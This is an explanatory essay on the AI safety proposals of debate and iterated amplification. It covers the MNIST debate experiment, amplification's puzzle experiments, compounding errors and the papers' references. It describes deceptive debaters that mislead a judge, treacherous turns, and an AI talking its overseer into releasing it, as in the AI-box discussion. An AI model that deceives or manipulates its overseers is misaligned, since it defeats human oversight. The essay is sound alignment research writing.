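The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an ordinary image-recognition network. The researchers trained one version to recognise digits from six pixels and another from four, chosen at random from the inked parts of each image. Given random pixels from new images, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers then stopped training the judge, because training it alongside the debaters would have required the right answers, and debate is supposed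 to work without them.

In each game, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing inked pixels to the judge, four or six in total, and the debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely won. In one example from OpenAI's blog post, the image is a 5 and Alice wants the judge to see a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

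Each debater was a search program, not a trained model. Before every move, it explored 10,000 possible continuations, checked how the judge would rate the final pixels in each, and used the results to choose the next pixel. The game is simple enough for this kind of search, which let the researchers estimate what near-perfect debaters would do without training any.

The honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the judge saw random pixels instead, its accuracy was 59.4% with six and 48.2% with four.

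The judge on its own had to pick from ten digits, while the judge in a debate chose between two and could be right half the time by guessing. To correct for this, the researchers had the liar play nine games on every image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. A judge who guessed at random would side with the honest player in all nine games only once in 512 images.

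This makes the numbers roughly comparable. If the judge saw the same random pixels in all nine games, the true digit would win all nine exactly when the judge rated it above every other digit, which is the same as naming it correctly. The honest player would therefore win 59.4% of the time. The comparison is only rough because the pixels in the real games change with the lie. Taking the worst of nine results from an imperfect search also favours the liar, so the researchers averaged three runs for each lie. Without averaging, the honest player won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

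The researchers also tried a harder version in which the liar doesn't have to name a digit in advance. The judge picks from all ten digits at the end, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one.

| Pixels | Judge alone | First to move | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
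| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The uncommitted version gives the cleaner comparison because the judge's job is the same as in the baseline and only the way of choosing pixels changes. With six pixels, replacing random choices with a contest between an honest player and a liar improved accuracy by 15 percentage points, and making the liar commit added another 14.5. Commitment mattered much more with four pixels, where the contest alone added 11.5 points and commitment added another 25.5. When the honest player had to go first with four pixels and an uncommitted liar, debate barely helped, with accuracy of 51.0% compared with 48.2% for random pixels.

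Commitment matters because it makes the liar keep defending the same digit. Without it, a liar whose 6 has been ruled out by the honest player can start arguing for a 3. "AI safety via debate" connects this to its argument about short debates, since stating a position in advance reduces the number of arguments the other side has to prepare for.

In most of the remaining errors, the dishonest debater had claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers suspected that this happened because debaters could use only pixels with ink as evidence. The best way to prove that a digit isn't an 8 is to show an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, and the rules didn't permit that.

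### How far the result goes

The experiment shows that the debate game can be played, and that the honest player has an advantage with this judge and these images. This was worth checking because if liars had won most of the time even here, there would have been little reason to try anything more ambitious.

After naming the digit, a lying agent in this game can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, because every pixel it reveals is real. In a debate about transit, an agent could invent a maintenance cost, and the judge would have to find out whether it was true. The game also uses no language, and its judge is a neural network with no preference among the digits. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind paper from November 2018, called the digit results promising but asked whether the truth would keep its advantage when people can't easily check the facts,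 and whether people could judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

The researchers also decided in advance which player would be honest. They argued that if an honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy and agents trained to win will learn it. That's reasonable for the images on which the honest player won. On the other 11.1%, at least one lie beat the truth, so an agent trained only to win would have a reason to tell it. Since the researchers didn't train the debaters, the experiment couldn't show whether training leads to honest play.

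The experiment also lacked a comparison with a single adviser. Debate did better than random pixels, but one agent choosing all six pixels to support whichever digit it likes might do better than random too. If that agent did as well as two debaters, the benefit would come from selecting the evidence, and the opponent would be unnecessary. Later experiments usually include this comparison. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beats a single adviser when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

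Hiding information from the judge is also an imperfect substitute for a difference in ability, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies as the core difficulty in designing such studies. A judge who lacks information can still reason just as well, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the judge can't follow the argument. Researchers can instead use a less capable model as the judge, but it may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

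### Cats, dogs and quantum computers

"AI safety via debate" also describes a website built for people to play all three roles. Two debaters look at a photo of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They can say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles to show the judge where things are. Each debater can reveal one pixel per game.

In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says the photo shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says the photo shows a dog playing in grass and the rectangle contains a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she has drawn. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit together, and eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel. Alice reveals that pixel and wins.

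One pixel is enough because the threat of revealing it keeps the debaters honest about colours. If Alice lies about a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she told the truth. This stops working when the debaters agree about the colours but disagree about what they mean. If both say that a patch is dark, but Alice says it's a nose and Bob says it's fur, revealing a pixel doesn't show who is right.

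People at OpenAI played the game informally, and the honest player usually won. They had to limit how quickly the judge could ask questions, to give the liar time to think. But they published no count of games or wins, and left formal experiments for later. The debaters were also no better at telling cats from dogs than the judge would have been if she had seen the photo.

Irving described a more demanding game on the podcast. Two people who knew about quantum computing debated whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, before a judge who had some technical background but didn't know the field. Irving argued the true side. A crude lie, such as a false definition of NP, would have failed immediately because the judge could look it up. An honest debater can also ask for the algorithm that supposedly solves these problems and look for the mistake in it.

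However, the judge had slightly misunderstood how Irving framed the question at the start. Nobody noticed, and the misunderstanding made Irving's case look harder than it was for the rest of the debate. He concluded that judges should probably interact more with the debaters, so that the debaters know what the judge is thinking. This would also help a dishonest debater find the judge's weak spots. By March 2019 OpenAI had run very few human debates, all informal.

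### The paper's own worries

"AI safety via debate" has a long section called "Reasons to worry", which raises several strong objections to the method. The first is that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to refute it with premises that the judge rejects, even though both debaters know they are true. The paper suggests taking a majority vote among several judges, choosing judges who are less prone to this bias, or training judges to resist it. It also suggests that knowing which questions people can't judge reliably might be enough.

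The judge may not understand the debate. "AI safety via debate" describes two agents arguing about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One of them, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. The agents narrow the dispute until the judge has to decide whether one line follows from three others, all about "functors" and "adjoints", which the judge has never heard of. The judge might manage it by looking only at the logic, just as anyone can see that if all florps are green and this is a florp, then it's green. The paper anticipates that readers will feel uneasy about this, and asks whether a debater could slip in a line that looks logical but isn't.

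Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one. One agent can summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces combine through a simple operation such as addition, as the prime counts did, but "AI safety via debate" leaves open whether it works in general. Even averages are awkward, because an agent defending a claim about the average height of everyone in the world has to keep halving the population until it reaches one person. Irving suggested a shortcut in which the judge picks a person at random and scores the claim by how far off it is. He had no complete answer for hunches, such as a forecaster's sense, based on years of weather data, that it will rain tomorrow.

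It would help if agents could admit when they don't know, so "AI safety via debate" proposes that judges reward an agent that successfully argues that a question can't be settled within the debate. Suppose Alice says that a game will take more than 100 moves to decide. She and Bob can test this by playing 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. But if it is too easy to argue that a question can't be settled, agents will do it every time. The paper considers this failure far better than a successful lie, which it says "could be disastrous".

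No theory guarantees that self-play training will settle at an equilibrium, either. Both agents could become honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again. Real agents will also never play perfectly. "AI safety via debate" suggests that almost-perfect agents might miss arguments but wouldn't try to mislead, though it calls this "far from a solid argument". Debating might also take more computing power than just answering, in which case developers in a hurry might not use it.

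"AI safety via debate" acknowledges that training a very capable AI system to be convincing "sounds dangerous". Rewarding both agents when both are honest wouldn't fix this, because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the agents could agree on the same lie and both be rewarded. Debate instead relies on each agent having something to gain by exposing the other. Irving hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, would eventually let one debater point to evidence of the other's real reasons, but nobody had combined interpretability with debate.

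### Why debate and amplification are nearly equivalent

"AI safety via debate" lists these problems for debate, but many also apply to iterated amplification because the two methods are so similar. Complexity theorists define PSPACE in two standard ways. One uses competitive games of polynomial length, which matches debate. The other uses recursion, where a procedure calls itself on smaller problems to polynomial depth, which matches the way amplification splits up questions.

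The prime-counting problem shows how amplification and debate are related. Amplification would count the primes in each half of the range by splitting it into quarters, and so on down to 16 separate numbers, and then add up the results. Debate uses the same tree of questions but follows only the branch where Bob says there is a mistake. If a strong opponent can't find a wrong answer anywhere in the tree, that is evidence that the whole tree is right. Amplification doesn't have to visit every branch during training either, since the model is supposed to generalise from the questions it has seen.

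Debate and amplification also rest on similar assumptions about people. Debate requires lying to be harder than arguing against a lie in front of a human judge, while amplification requires it to be harder than questioning a lie. Irving doubted that people could learn to break questions down reliably enough, but Christiano was more hopeful. If the question was where to go on vacation, Christiano expected a person to start by asking what would be a good way to choose, whereas Irving's debaters would immediately propose Alaska or Bali.

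The methods still differ in how the model learns. A debater gets one verdict for the whole game and must work out which of its statements helped, so it needs reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of amplification, the model gets an answer to copy for each question, so supervised learning is enough. "AI safety via debate" notes that researchers could make either method learn more like the other, for example by starting debaters off with statements written by people.

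## How is iterated amplification supposed to work, and what did its experiments show?

In iterated amplification, a person called H answers questions with the help of several copies of a model called X. X then learns to give the same answers without H. Since a person can't take part in millions of training examples, Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H′, which learns to do H's share of the work. The system runs four processes at the same time:

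1. It picks a question. H asks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, H asks another, and so on for a fixed number of turns. Then H answers the original question. The system records the whole exchange.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H does, meaning which subquestions H asks and what answer H finally gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system saves each question with its final answer.
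4. X trains on these pairs, so it learns to give the final answer straight away.

In the transit example, H′ would learn how the planner compares two designs: she asks about usefulness, cost and risk, then weighs the replies. It wouldn't have to learn what a tunnel costs, because X answers that question. H′ should therefore need much less data than a model that learns the whole task. But H has to keep supplying examples throughout training, because X's replies change as X improves and H will respond to them differently.

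X starts by answering at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easy questions to X and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. If this keeps working, X's answers end up close to what an enormous team of copies of H would say, which makes X a practical approximation of HCH.

Each of X's training answers comes from one round of splitting, but X learns to produce the answer directly, by any method, and doesn't learn to split questions itself. X also gets more information than H does. For a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document, X gets the whole document, while H sees the questions and answers and perhaps a few short passages.

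### Thirteen steps through a permutation

One of the puzzles in the experiments uses permutations. A permutation of the numbers 1 to 8 sends each number to one of the eight, and never sends two numbers to the same place. For example:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

Where does 1 end up after 13 steps? H doesn't see the permutation, but knows a rule for cutting the problem in half. If σ is the permutation and σᵏ means applying it k times, then

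σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Thirteen steps are therefore six steps, another six, and one more.

| H's subquestion | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does 1 go in 6 steps? | X | 3 |
| Where does 3 go in 6 steps? | X | 8 |
| Where does 8 go in 1 step? | Direct lookup | 5 |

H answers 5, and X trains to give that answer immediately.

The paper calls the last subquestion a primitive question. The system looks up the correct answer instead of asking X, and facts about the permutation reach H through these lookups.

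Nobody gave the system the answer to the 13-step question, but 5 is correct as long as X was right about both sets of six steps. X learned to answer six-step questions from examples in which H asked for three steps twice. It learned to answer three-step questions from examples that H built entirely out of lookups. The lookups and H's rule therefore determine the right answer to every longer question, so X can improve without labels for the final answers.

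Fully splitting the question would still take 13 lookups, and a 63-step question would take 63. X avoids this work by learning to answer the intermediate questions directly.

### Learning without a score

Amplification closely resembles expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They used it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. As in AlphaGo Zero, a neural network learns to imitate a slower search program and then guides the search towards promising moves. In one test, the search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without the network.

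The difference from amplification, as Yudkowsky had pointed out, is that a game has a winner. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows where this matters. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the rules give each finished game a score z of −1, 0 or +1. AlphaZero's network outputs a prediction v of that score and a set of probabilities p for the possible moves. It trains to make this quantity small:

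(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large network weights

Here π is the set of probabilities the search assigns to the moves. The first term pulls the network's predictions towards the results of games, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards π. Amplification has a version of the second term but nothing like the first. If AlphaZero's search overrates a position, AlphaZero will lose games from that position and the network will learn to rate it lower. In amplification, if H combines X's answers badly, X learns the bad answer and nothing in the training corrects it.

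In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano agreed with a reader that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments. A model that learns from answers it helped to produce could easily start producing nonsense, so it was worth testing whether the training works even on simple problems.

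### The five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues wrote a short program to play H in each of their five puzzles.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number go after k steps? | Take half the steps, then the other half, plus one if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, in a list where most variables are defined from two earlier ones? | Look up how x is defined, then ask for the values of those two variables | 6,000 |
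| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first point along the way, then for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask the same question from there | 20,000 |

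X was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and the researchers trained it from scratch on each puzzle. The puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64, which for permutations means shuffling 64 numbers. The size increased whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from H′ and X, so X also moved on to larger puzzles without anyone checking its answers against the correct ones.

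The shortest-path program is the most interesting of the five because it doesn't always break the question into smaller ones. When H is asked for the first point on the shortest path from x to y, it asks X the same question. H then gets a second suggestion by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are next to x, H asks X to compare their distances to y and keeps the closer one. X's first guesses are useless, but a random neighbour is sometimes right, and keeping the better suggestion makes X's next guess a little better. This only works if X can also judge distances, which it learns at the same time through the same process.

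### What the experiments found

The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the true answers. X learned all five puzzles with amplification, and was at most modestly slower than with supervised learning. The researchers wanted to show that a model could nearly keep up without the true answers. They didn't expect it to beat supervised learning, where seeing those answers is an obvious advantage.

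Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. The researchers ran X and H′ between three and ten times to produce each training answer, then trained X on that answer about ten times, so producing answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. They produced the answers on a separate machine while X trained, so training took no more time overall.

The biggest difference was in how much outside information each method needed. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. If a person spent a minute on each call, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours, which is expensive but possible. Ten million answers at the same speed would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

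X still trained on tens of millions of questions, but H′ and X produced the answers. Each training run had at least 100,000 batches, with 50 permutations or other puzzles per batch and up to 128 questions about each one. Training needed fewer calls to H because H′ had to learn only a rule like "halve the number of steps". The researchers expected realistic tasks to require many more calls to H, but they thought that learning to split a task would usually remain much easier than learning the task itself.

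Training was also stable, and the main doubt about learning without a score had been whether it would be. H′ consulted an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one, because early tests suggested that this made training steadier.

### No person took part

The most important simplification is that H was a program. According to the paper, the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They also don't show whether a model could learn the messy way a person would decompose them. The halving rule for a permutation is always correct and fits on one line, whereas a planner comparing transit designs has no such rule.

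OpenAI said in its blog post that using a real person would introduce complications and that it planned to use one later. Christiano had earlier recommended starting with people. In *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the forum copy of his 2016 post, he wrote that the most worthwhile experiments would probably amplify a person, for example by having many people who each think for an hour work together. The obstacle that interested him most was an idea slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand, and none of the five puzzles contains such an idea.

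The paper lists other simplifications besides using puzzles with known solutions. In the experiments, X learned by copying the answers that it and H produced together. For many important tasks, the researchers expected instead to learn a reward from X and H working together, then train X to maximise it. That would reintroduce the risk of X exploiting flaws in its reward, which the experiments didn't test.

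Choosing the training questions is a less obvious problem, because X can help only with the kinds of subquestion it has practised. For permutations, the researchers could make sure that short questions came up often enough alongside long ones. But a planner might need to ask about interest rates, construction noise or how many people will ride a bus in ten years, and someone would have to include all of these in the training questions before knowing what she will ask.

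### Does splitting only need to help a little?

Amplification rests on the assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of the model X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a weak assumption, because splitting a question only has to help "at all". If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X can learn from them, and the next ten copies will start out better than the last ten did.

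"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compares the copies to a human organisation and gives several reasons why working together is easier for the copies. The group is allowed to be very inefficient. Its members can work one after another, which suits tasks that people can't do in parallel. And each copy is trained only to answer its question, so nobody has to manage office politics or competing interests. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these difficulties.

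This is a good argument that one round of amplification will often help, but the method needs many rounds. Anthony and colleagues point out that progress in expert iteration depends on how much better the search is than the network and how closely the network can match it. Similarly, in amplification, splitting has to improve performance by more than imperfect imitation reduces it. If the group does 10% better than X and the new X loses 5% of the group's performance when imitating it, the new X is still 4.5% better than the old one. If it loses 10%, it is 1% worse.

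Decomposition also has to keep helping. In Christiano's textbook example, people without calculus might improve their account of general relativity in every round and still never get close to a good one. The puzzles couldn't reveal such a limit because their rules work equally well at every size; halving, for example, is as useful for 60 steps as for 6.

When there is no score, the goal is only implicit in how H combines the answers. If the planner always gives too much weight to construction costs, X will learn to do the same, and adding more copies of X won't fix it.

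### How errors build up

A 13-step answer is right only if both six-step answers are right, so mistakes can multiply. Suppose that every answer depends on two subanswers, that lookups are always correct, and that X adds a new mistake to a small fraction ε of the answers it learns. After d levels of splitting, X's accuracy would be

(1 − ε)^(2ᵈ − 1).

Five levels are enough for 63 steps. If ε is 0.1%, X would be right 97% of the time after five levels, but only 36% after ten. If ε is 1%, X would be right 73% of the time after five levels.

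This calculation is too pessimistic about the actual experiments. Christiano and colleagues found that, as the calculation describes, X was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and X it was copying, and that combination was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below. But the losses were small, and X could recover from its early mistakes. The system replaced each training answer with a new one after about ten uses, so as X got better at short questions, the answers to the long ones improved too.

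Later work shows what can happen without this kind of renewal. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on easy problems with correct answers, then on the models' own answers to slightly harder problems, and so on. Nobody split the problems up, and each round's answers stayed in the training data. When adding numbers written backwards, a model that started with 16 digits reached 100. But after seven rounds of multiplication, a model first trained on numbers of up to five digits could correctly multiply only 13.7% of pairs of six-digit numbers. On mazes, the models' answers got worse each round until training collapsed, which the researchers call an "error avalanche".

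They largely solved this by training several models separately and keeping only the answers on which most or all of them agreed. For multiplication they also discarded suspiciously short answers, and the models went on to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. Amplification could use a similar vote. But voting removes only mistakes the models don't share, so if every copy has learned the planner's preference for cheap construction, they will all agree on answers that reflect it.

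OpenAI ran into compounding errors when it tried a version of amplification with people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to summarise short passages of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, while a fixed program divided up the text. More than 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7. On average, though, the model did much worse than people, and its summaries of whole books got lower ratings than its work on any of the individual steps.

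The model mistakenly reported a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* when a man was asking the heroine to dance. It saw only the passage in which he asks for her hand, not the rest of the chapter, which makes his meaning clear. The people judging the next level up couldn't notice the error because they compared each summary only with the summaries it was based on.

### Judgments that may not split

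Better checking might catch the marriage proposal, since the correct reading is somewhere in the chapter. It is harder to see what would help when no single part of a task contains the answer. OpenAI's 2018 post gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could split this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The last part may be as hard as the original problem, because a clever attack might look harmless on each machine separately.

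Ought, the nonprofit that was testing amplification's assumptions with people, found similar problems in a much simpler setting. Its experiment used film reviews by Roger Ebert (Ought, 2020). Someone who had read the whole review made a claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotes. A second reader added quotes to rebut them. Other people, who hadn't read the review, each judged one step of the argument, and the claim counted as true only if every step seemed likely to hold.

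Without evidence, the judges assessed 55% of the 49 claims correctly, about what guessing would give. This rose to 65% with quotes and 69% with both quotes and smaller claims. With both, they accepted 11 claims, 10 of them correctly, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. This modest success is uncertain because Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave 59% or 55%. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020), the researcher Wei Dai said the experiments didn't seem very conclusive.

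Many of the failures came from careless claims or confusing steps, which more practice could fix. Others came from the reviews themselves. Ebert might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quote would convey this to a judge. Ought expected larger arguments with more steps to help, and they may, but each added step gives a judge another chance to make a mistake.

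Keeping the parts separate can also limit performance when a model does all the work. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that when a language model answers subquestions in isolation, its stated reasoning more accurately reflects how it reached its answer, but its performance improves less than when it reasons through the whole question in one piece.

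X gets all the material, not just the separate parts, and can find its own way to an answer. This helps it work faster, but may not help it detect what the splitting missed. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which resentment builds up through small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. A model that read the whole book might detect the resentment. But in amplification, its training answer would come from someone who had combined the chapter summaries and didn't know about the resentment, so the model would learn to leave it out.

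## What changed when blog posts became research papers?

By the time OpenAI released the amplification paper, Christiano and his critics had been arguing in public for years about whether people can split up hard judgments. The paper included very little of that argument, though the debate paper included more. Both papers also used different terms from the blog posts and connected the ideas to different earlier work.

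### Aligned agents and training signals

The posts are about whether agents like Arthur are trying to do what people want. The amplification paper starts instead from the lack of a good training signal, a problem any machine-learning researcher would recognise.

| Christiano's posts | The amplification paper |
|---|---|
| Hugh, the overseer | A weak expert, H |
| Arthur, the agent | A strong learner, X |
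| An aligned agent | A good training signal |
| A problem too hard for Hugh to judge | A task "beyond human scale" |
| HCH | No equivalent term |

A claim about training signals is narrower than a claim about alignment, because a model can learn from a perfect signal and still behave badly in situations its training didn't cover. The narrower claim is also easier to test. On the permutation puzzle, the researchers could check whether X gave the right answers, but nothing X did there could have counted as trying to help.

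In the new terms, amplification might also interest researchers who aren't worried about AI's long-term effects. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it could extend machine learning to new tasks as well as address those worries.

The biggest loss was HCH, which Christiano had meant as a definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", the target for a trained system. A trace of this survives in the amplification paper's appendix on transit systems, which notes that without an outside measure of quality, the way a person splits up a task can define the task. This is a much stronger claim than saying that splitting is an efficient way to get labels, because it means that whatever answer the process reaches counts as the right one, including on questions of value. The paper hardly argues for this claim.

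Irving still used the older framing when he spoke to an audience interested in safety. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2019, he explained debate using "reflective equilibrium" and "coherent extrapolated volition", two terms that the debate paper doesn't use. Reflective equilibrium is philosophers' name for the views people would hold after working through every consideration until their beliefs fit together. Coherent extrapolated volition, a related idea from the AI safety literature, is what people would want if they had thought for much longer. Irving said that amplification and debate each define that long reflection and provide an algorithm for approximating it.

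The debate paper changed the vocabulary less. Irving, Christiano and Amodei write about "AI alignment" throughout, and they use two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

### What a paper has to spell out

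Running experiments forced the researchers to make decisions that the posts could leave open, such as what H should do when X's answers contradict each other. In the puzzles, H then answers with a question mark, and X learns to copy it. But question marks are easy to predict, so X might seem to have mastered a puzzle when it had only learned to predict them. The researchers therefore left question marks out when they measured whether X was ready for larger puzzles. The appendices record choices like this, along with the size of the network and the mix of questions, which gives another team most of what it would need to repeat the work.

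The debate proposal improved when it was treated as a game like any other. In Go, a player who is behind often starts a large, risky fight, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. A losing debater has the same reason to gamble, possibly by lying. Framing the problem this way let Irving and his co-authors suggest that the judge give a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner, so that a debater no longer gains from a desperate move that usually makes things worse. But the judge then has to make finer judgments.

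Another idea from Go could help if speaking first or second turns out to be an advantage. The second player in Go receives 6.5 extra points, and a judge who gives scores could similarly add points for the disadvantaged side.

### The reference lists

The amplification paper cites 23 works, one of them listed twice. Eight are about learning goals from people. Some of these cover inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers what reward they seem to be pursuing. Six are about neural networks that learn algorithms or divide problems up, and three are about game-playing programs, including Anthony and colleagues' paper on expert iteration. One describes the Transformer. The remaining five are about badly chosen objectives or AI safety, including the debate paper and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

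None of the 23 references is a post by Christiano. The list also includes nothing by Cotra, who had written the closest earlier description of the method, or by Yudkowsky or Armstrong.

The list includes OpenAI's own blog post on faulty reward functions, so researchers' occasional reluctance to cite blog posts can't fully explain why Christiano's are missing. The debate paper's 33 references include a wider range of informal sources: two OpenAI blog posts, a psychology blog, an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab* about competitive debating, and Yudkowsky's web page on his AI-box experiment, in which he played an AI system using only text to try to talk a person into letting it out. They don't include any of Christiano's posts either.

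Christiano co-wrote both papers, so nobody was taking credit for his ideas. The omission mattered more to readers, who weren't pointed to four years of argument about the method, and to people like Cotra who had helped to explain it. It also hides some of debate's history, which "AI safety via debate" covers in one sentence about finding debate while trying to understand amplification. In a forum discussion after the paper came out, Christiano mentioned that he already had an argument for debates in 2015. His argument was that a strategic debater could steer towards an error so deep in a tree of subquestions that ordinary training might never reach it.

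Other lab researchers did cite the safety literature. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, DeepMind's paper from that November, cites earlier work on defining the problem, including work by Nate Soares of MIRI and a 2017 work by Christiano alone. Researchers could evidently cite this literature and still present their paper as machine learning.

### The objections that made it into print

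In the amplification paper's discussion section, Christiano and colleagues address one objection from the forums, that people may not be able to coordinate copies of a model well enough for the copies to help. They leave a convincing demonstration to future work and explain "why we think this is likely", mainly by comparing the copies to a human organisation. They don't mention the general relativity textbook or Yudkowsky's Hessian-free challenge, which are the best reasons to think that splitting a task among copies eventually stops helping. A reader of the paper would come away more hopeful than a reader of Christiano's blog.

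Yudkowsky's worry about imitation is also absent from the papers. In the forum discussion of the debate paper, Christiano largely agreed that an inexact copy can lose what matters. He gave the example of a robot that roughly imitates the movements of picking up a glass and so may not pick it up. He preferred to combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which depends on solving the problem of informed oversight, but he thought he would have to solve that anyway.

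The puzzles avoid the difficulty because X only has to give answers one or two symbols long, which it can copy exactly. A transit plan would be much longer and harder to copy. The paper says that many important tasks will need a learned reward instead of copied answers, but its discussion section doesn't explain how an overseer would handle the difficulty in those tasks.

In the same forum discussion, Christiano also said that any task could be split by asking for two solutions, generating a third at random, and keeping the best. He warned that this was dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because the system ends up with whatever scores well. H's program for the shortest-path puzzle does nearly the same when it keeps the better of two suggested first steps. This is harmless in the puzzle, where getting closer to the destination is exactly what H wants. But if the planner chose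 between transit reports this way, she would be selecting for reports that look good to her. The appendix that sets out the program doesn't mention this danger.

The debate paper covers far more of the blog posts' ideas, usually in new words. Informed oversight becomes a proposal to let each debater see the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally) from earlier turns. Irving and his co-authors thought this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Refuting a lie could still be hard because Bob might know that Alice is lying but have to convince a judge who can't read activations.

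Yudkowsky had also worried about agents who carry out a calculation that none of them understands. "AI safety via debate" describes a similar case, in which the judge can follow any three consecutive statements in a debate but not all hundred. Such a judge is still powerful in theory. An amateur can referee a game of Go between masters by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But the paper suggests that people restricted in this way may make more mistakes. It also notes that a good argument may rely on a method of reasoning new to the judge, as probability theory once was, and that a debater might be unable to convince the judge that the method is sound.

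Armstrong objected that a system may fail in circumstances unlike its training. "AI safety via debate" mostly responds that debate isn't meant to solve this problem. It adds that the agents could be unsafe during training even if they would be honest by the end.

"AI safety via debate" cites the AI-box page when it discusses whether a debater could manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. The authors suggest keeping statements short, since a single sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate the judge, and they hope the other debater would expose a longer attempt. They admit that this fails if the first successful attempt sets the system free. Christiano could write on his own blog without compromising with anyone, but the paper had co-authors. When a forum reader asked whether the passage was more optimistic than he was, he called the language a compromise, though "not far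 from my view". He thought short statements would help without fixing the problem.

The paper also raises at least one difficulty that has no equivalent in the forum arguments about amplification. Suppose the city wants to know what a typical day on its new bus network would be like, and any bus may be late by chance. Alice describes a day on which every delay is believable, but they all happen to hit the same route. Bob can't win by pointing out a false step, because there isn't one. He could describe a different believable day, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair description. Irving and his co-authors leave this problem open.

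### "In review"

The May version of the debate paper relies heavily on a work it cites as "Amplification. In review, 2018". One section compares debate with amplification in detail, and another borrows from amplification to argue that training a system to debate need not make it weaker. Readers couldn't see the cited paper until October, five and a half months later. Cotra's account of the method had been public since at least March, but the debate paper didn't refer readers to it. The October revision cited the newly public preprint instead.

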